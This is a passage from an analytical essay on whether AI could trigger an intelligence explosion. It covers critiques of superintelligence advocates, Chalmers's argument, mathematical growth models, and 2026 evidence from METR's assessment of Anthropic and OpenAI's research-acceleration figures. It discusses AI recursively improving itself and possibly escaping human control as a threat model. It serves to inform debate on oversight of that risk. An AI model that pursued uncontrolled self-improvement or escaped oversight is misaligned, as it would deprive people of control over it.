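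Ceglowski also uses the outside view in a second way, which has held up better. He argues that believing in superintelligence makes some people grandiose. They think that a machine might take over the world, so they had better take it over first. In his opinion, people who reach extraordinary conclusions by long chains of abstract reasoning, and feel sure of them, are the wrong ones to run a culture. This is a judgment about whom to trust with power, and voters making it should examine the believers' character and interests. A person could think that Altman is right about the technology and still not want him to control it.

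Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the values behind them come from twentieth-century eugenics. They also say that racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability.

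Some of transhumanism's links to eugenics are clear. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading eugenicist. But Francis Galton, who gave eugenics its name, also developed statistical correlation, and nobody thinks calculating a correlation is bigoted for that reason. So Gebru and Torres need evidence about what AI developers do now and whom their products harm. The scanner that flagged Costanza-Chock is such evidence, and it would count just as much if its designers had never heard of transhumanism.

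Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, because it groups together people who want opposite things. Some longtermists want to build superintelligence quickly, and others want to ban it. Gebru and Torres also recommend something that doesn't depend on a theory of ideology, which is that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety rules, instead of one system meant to do everything. For example, a program that matches kidney donors has a defined task, and a hospital can tell when it goes wrong.

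### Believers who want to stop it

In September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's posts caused such alarm when others had said the same for years, and that so few journalists examined where the claim came from. He has a point about expertise, since building a language model doesn't qualify anyone to predict how governments and voters will respond to it.

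Yet Coxon's warning fits poorly with the theory that such warnings serve the companies. He accused his employers and, according to Alexander, probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the row as a problem for Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. It also reports that the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty to regulate superintelligence.

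Other insiders who take the danger seriously had already opposed their employers' plans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the three companies' leaders. The leaders' absence is roughly what O'Sullivan would predict, but Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company z.AI, did sign.

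An unlikely alliance signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that recursively improves itself, while the company itself warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and rejects its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, Steven Pinker, who has long doubted such predictions, Émile Torres, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies Verdon with effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

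They could all sign because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic without endorsing or disputing it. Soares presumably objects to the race, and Verdon to the "self-serving regulation" that the signatories accuse Anthropic of seeking. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that self-improving AI is near or that it would be dangerous. It does show that skeptics aren't the only people who make the charge about power, since some of those most convinced that the Singularity is possible are also among the least willing to let a company bring it about.

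Anthropic can answer that it has asked for restraint. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should stop anyway and press for binding laws that would stop its rivals too. Such laws would remove the excuse about rivals, at least within the countries that adopted them.

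O'Sullivan's proposals are close to Aguirre's. He wants workers to have a say over the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses of AI such as facial recognition. He also suggests that developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research. The two could support the same treaty, even though Aguirre fears a machine that nobody can control and O'Sullivan fears the companies that own it.

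## The technical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Aguirre's fear of a machine that nobody can control depends partly on how quickly AI systems could improve themselves, which can't be determined from their builders' motives. Academics had mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion when the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument for it in numbered premises, so that opponents could see exactly which ones they had to deny.

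### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

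"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line is also qualified with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban, so a treaty that stopped the research would not refute Chalmers's argument.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be as intelligent as the original. He measures intelligence by behavior, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the simulation would be conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right software. Developers have since made much of their progress in AI without simulating a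 brain.

In a 2009 talk that The New Atlantis reported, Chalmers said the second premise requires an "extendible method", meaning one that can keep producing greater intelligence. He said neither having children nor copying brains is such a method. Two clever parents may have a cleverer child, but they can't repeat the procedure to get ever cleverer children. Training a neural network looks more extendible, since developers have improved the results for years with more computing power and better algorithms.

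The third premise relies on Good's reasoning, which leaves open how much better each machine is than the last. Most of the later technical work is about that question.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but not better. Suppose computers are designed by programs running on them, and these programs initially need two years to double computer speed. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. If each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence would grow without limit within the same four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks human brains are far below the physical limits.

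### Three early replies

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about something like the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to learn anything further. They thought human-level software would require a detailed understanding of human thought, and expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near. The brake may well apply to neuroscience, but engineers got around much of it by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, even though nobody fully understands how those networks work.

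Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit. He had earlier coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems, objecting that scientists also need experiments, which take time. General-purpose models have since improved at many tasks at once, which weakens his argument about intelligence, although their abilities are still uneven. His argument about experiments has held up better, and economists now try to measure how much experiments limit AI research.

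Also in 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thought scientific progress was roughly linear, despite exponential growth in the number of scientists. He also wrote that no person had ever designed anything smarter than themselves, because human intelligence depends on a whole civilization. This argument is less persuasive now that machines have proved theorems their designers couldn't, though the machines were trained on data that civilization produced. Chollet's observation about science anticipates the main objection of the philosopher David Thorstad.

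### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. An intelligence explosion has to continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

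Thorstad considers such growth so unlikely in advance that its defenders need very strong evidence. He warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising steeply. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations forecast that Thorstad cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion.

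He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first and then take longer and longer to find the rest. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but a given amount of research effort became eighteen times less productive.

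The chip example also suggests a reply. Progress continued because companies multiplied their research effort. They had to pay for each extra engineer, whereas a more efficient AI system lets its owner run more AI researchers on the same chips. Thorstad's figures show that ideas do get harder to find, but a self-improving system might add researchers fast enough to more than compensate.

### The growth equation

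Mathematicians and economists often represent this contest with a single equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly present capability contributes to further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). As the AI improves, this rate falls if r is less than 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is more than 1.

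Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solutions are (1 + t/2)^2 for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)^2 for r = 1.5:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

When r is 1.5, the first quadrupling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches the limit of two years. Whenever r is more than 1, capability reaches infinity 1/(r − 1) years from this starting point. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a more general formula for the latest date by which this could happen. It would take ten years if r were 1.1 and a hundred if r were 1.01, so an r above 1 doesn't mean that anything dramatic will happen soon.

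Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world by the date its solution becomes infinite, but it may be accurate for a long time before then.

### Where the exponent comes from

To estimate r, researchers first have to decide what A is, and intelligence has no agreed unit. A chess program's rating can rise by the same number of points each year while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Economists often avoid the difficulty by letting A stand for efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. They then borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of technology:

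dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 74 percent faster. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29 percent with the same researchers.

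Now suppose that AI does all the research. The labor available is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too. With the values above, r is 1.3. The extra labor multiplies the growth rate by 1.74 and the scarcity of ideas multiplies it by 0.71, so the growth rate rises by 23 percent with each doubling. If β were 1.2 instead, r would be 0.6 and the growth rate would fall by 24 percent with each doubling.

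Other papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. Readers therefore can't compare estimates from two papers without checking how each defines r.

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past periods of steady technological growth by dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 1.25 percent a year for technology and 4 percent for research effort, which gives a ratio of about 0.3, far too low for an explosion. But by the paper's calculation, a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort could still bring more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate. Progress can therefore be extremely fast without an explosion if something other than that progress keeps multiplying the researchers.

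Since A measures efficiency here, Ord calls the result a labor explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower limit, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement and finds that slow progress in either can hold back growth. Better efficiency works like population growth, and without it a fixed number of AI researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. If that happens too slowly, people become the bottleneck. For example, if people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can't become more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the other nine-tenths instantly.

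### Curves that flatten

Ito warned that the start of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. He is right, and few defenders of an intelligence explosion would disagree. But the objection is weak until somebody says where the curve will flatten.

Suppose that A would double about every eight months if nothing held it back, but has a ceiling at a million times its starting level. If growth is logistic (an S-curve), A reaches 100,000 times its starting level after 11.6 years. A forecast that ignored the ceiling would give 11.5 years, a difference that anyone living through those years would hardly notice. If the ceiling were at four times the starting level, the objection that growth has a ceiling would be decisive.

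World population illustrates both possibilities. Thorstad counts from 1900, which gives about a sevenfold increase by the end of a period of very rapid growth. But Ord cites a study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population growth rate had been rising for most of the past million years, roughly in proportion to population size. Kremer's figures start at about 125,000 people, so population grew more than 60,000-fold on the way to leveling off. Growth slowed because as people became richer, they had fewer children, which broke the loop in which more people led to more technology and more technology led to more people.

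Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, set by the limits of what any reasoner could do, silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He adds that an explosion may stop well short of them all because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Some ceilings are clearly low. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

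*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes how a self-improvement loop could start and then stop, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows while each patient infects more than one other person, and shrinks once too few people are left to infect. In Burtsev's model, the number is the boost that an improvement gives to further research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements build on themselves. As AI approaches a ceiling, progress gets harder and the number eventually drops below 1, though a new scientific approach could raise the ceiling.

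The number can be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can also be below 1 while progress is very rapid, if people and money are driving it. A steep curve on a chart of AI capabilities is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI system became slightly better every second and immediately used the improvement. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

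If each round adds A^2 to A, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous equation with r = 2, the same system reaches infinity in the time of a single round. Growth in separate rounds is still much faster than exponential, but if each round takes a fixed time, such as six months, the system remains finite after any number of years.

To reach infinity by a fixed date, the system has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on total two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have no finite total. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding just 1 to A each time will do.

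Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Training a large model takes months, and developing the next chipmaking technology can take decades. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes soon run out if the model stays the same.

Suppose each round raises capability by half, the first takes twelve months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, capability would become infinite after ten years. If rounds can't be shorter than one month, they reach that minimum after about nine years, when capability is roughly 17,000 times its starting level. Capability then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 130 a year, until something else stops it. This resembles the course Ord finds plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential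 growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

So growth can be faster than exponential for a long time without approaching a mathematical singularity, and in Ord's model this is the normal case. But this offers little reassurance. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

Some measures of AI could even become infinite without much happening. Suppose A is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on the test's tasks, A is infinite, but the system may still be unable to do other things. Ord warns of this problem with METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete.

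### Whether computing power limits research

Ord's derivation holds computing power fixed and assumes that adding AI researchers still speeds up progress. But AI researchers have to test ideas by training models, and their experiments compete for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how well labor can substitute for computing power.

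Extra researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take large ones. If they can do this well enough, a fixed stock of chips doesn't prevent an explosion. At the other extreme, more researchers would be useless without more experiments, and vice versa. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause one.

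One estimate of how well computing power and employees substitute for each other uses the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. An intelligence explosion remains possible if the elasticity is above 1.

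Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labor substitutes for computing power very well. In their second model, the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the companies' best models. A company with ten times as many chips can't run any more of these experiments if its best model has also become ten times as large. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor can't make up for a shortage of these experiments.

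We can't tell from the data which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second model, this means that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

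Cunningham and colleagues describe another way computing power could limit progress. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, improving algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving it further, even to a million, adds nothing until new data centers increase training compute.

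### Too many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers might get in one another's way. The exponent λ allows for this, but each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.8, going from 100 million researchers to 200 million speeds up progress by 74 percent, the same as going from 100 to 200. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible.

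He imagines a factory where robots build robots. Adding engineers, however many, can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. If a second training run depends on the result of the first, and each takes two months, the pair takes four months. More chips allow more pairs to run at once, but only a technical advance, such as faster chips, makes each pair shorter.

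Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. AI systems have some advantages here because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Technology can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. An accurate simulation of the factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes together. Trammell therefore adds the growth of this "parallelization technology" to the usual models. If it keeps pace with the number of researchers, the models' predictions don't change. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it grows more slowly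 still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which of these cases applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing at what size extra agents mostly repeat others' work. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, but thinks the usual evidence doesn't establish that it will happen, let alone when.

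### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine the feedback effects into one test of whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, but they reserve that term for growth that becomes infinite.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The test for an intelligence explosion is whether a 1 percent improvement in the algorithms leads, through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1 percent. Progress accelerates if it does, but the effect dies away if the further improvement is less than 1 percent.

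They have rough figures for two of the three steps. The efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency, a much better return than in the economy as a whole. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. An extra 1 percent of efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 0.065 points increases research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

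For the remaining step, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a compounding gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, an extra 1 percent of research effort leads to a further 0.6 percent or so, then 0.3 percent, and so on. The total is a little over 2 percent, so the loop amplifies progress but doesn't sustain it.

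Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9 percent return is less reassuring than it looks, because it is an average and they believe the return has been rising. If the first eight points had each added 2 percent and the last eight had each added 17 percent, the total gain would still be about fourfold, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. *TasteVal* (2026) adds that the calculation leaves out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments, which lets researchers learn more from the same computing power. That skill would also ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

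Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably improve some parts of its own development much more than others. Suppose that training a model takes two consecutive processes of 50 days each. If AI makes the second a hundred times faster, training still takes 50.5 days, which is less than twice as fast as before.

AI progress could also accelerate on tasks whose results a computer can check, without AI improving nearly as much at anything else. These tasks include writing faster code and proving theorems, which are also useful for building AI. A feedback loop could therefore speed up progress on such tasks while AI's judgment about messier matters improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover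 a method of learning that works more widely.

Other loops could add to the acceleration. Better AI brings in more money, which companies can spend on more chips and data. These loops are slower because they depend on building things, and people can block them. Local opposition, a defeater in Chalmers's terms, helped to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

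In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill, who worked on both papers about bottlenecks, write that the evidence for any one of the proposed obstacles is not overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". AI companies have much of the evidence that could reduce this uncertainty, such as how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and how much more their researchers achieve with each new model.

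## Whether AI is now speeding up its own improvement

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the evidence that AI companies usually keep private. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that it probably was, but Anthropic didn't let them publish most of their reasons.

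### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

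Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed assumptions such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores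 were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

A slow starting period could also exaggerate the change. Suppose Anthropic's models normally gain 10 points a year but gained only 7 in the period METR used for comparison. A year in which they gained 14 would then look like a doubling, though it was only 1.4 times the normal pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change somewhat more plausible.

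The published scores alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a nearly threefold one. METR's confidence in a doubling rests partly on evidence readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment as a result.

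There is some reason to want an outside check on Anthropic's account of its progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a securities filing that it amended on November 10, Anthropic said it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

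### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic may have sped up partly by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagree. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

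In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

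Still, a large gain for each researcher is compatible with a modest gain for the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before.

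Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling progress without extra computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times as much work, and she raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the polls. But her figure assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did.

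Computing power for experiments may also have grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute when its researchers become faster. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress in algorithms is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if compute also triples. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

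This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate part of a company's computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive and the company responds by buying more chips, AI has still helped cause the faster progress, but the feedback loop then includes the slower steps of raising money and making chips.

### What the companies hand over to AI

OpenAI published its own figures two weeks after METR, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It sorted the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents by how long they would take a person, then estimated how many the agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

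| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users.

These success rates matter more for a loop that runs without people than for one that includes them. Suppose a project consists of five successive tasks, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and nobody steps in to repair a failure. The agents would finish the project about 2 percent of the time. If a researcher checked each step, the same agents could still save a lot of work. Full automation might nevertheless arrive quickly, because gains on single tasks compound over a project. At March's success rate of 23 percent, the agents would have finished fewer than one such project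 in a thousand, so doubling that rate made them 32 times as likely to finish all five tasks. At 90 percent per task, they would finish 59 percent of the projects.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, which weakens the comparison between March and October. The figures understate progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. The work is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000.

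In an earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than measures such as the amount of code its researchers write, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

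Anthropic's figures for code illustrate the warning. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The multiple was over 45 by the third quarter, according to an October securities filing. If the company's models are improving twice as fast as before, the pace of improvement has grown far less than the amount of code.

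Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster without changing its results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Companies can't expect a similar gain on their largest training runs, which engineers have already spent years speeding up.

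Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

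Anthropic has less solid evidence about Claude's judgment. Its researchers collected 129 moments when someone investigating a problem had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This shows that newer models do better than older ones, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

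In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But this estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which would overestimate Claude's share if they overrate AI-written plans.

### Questions without an answer key

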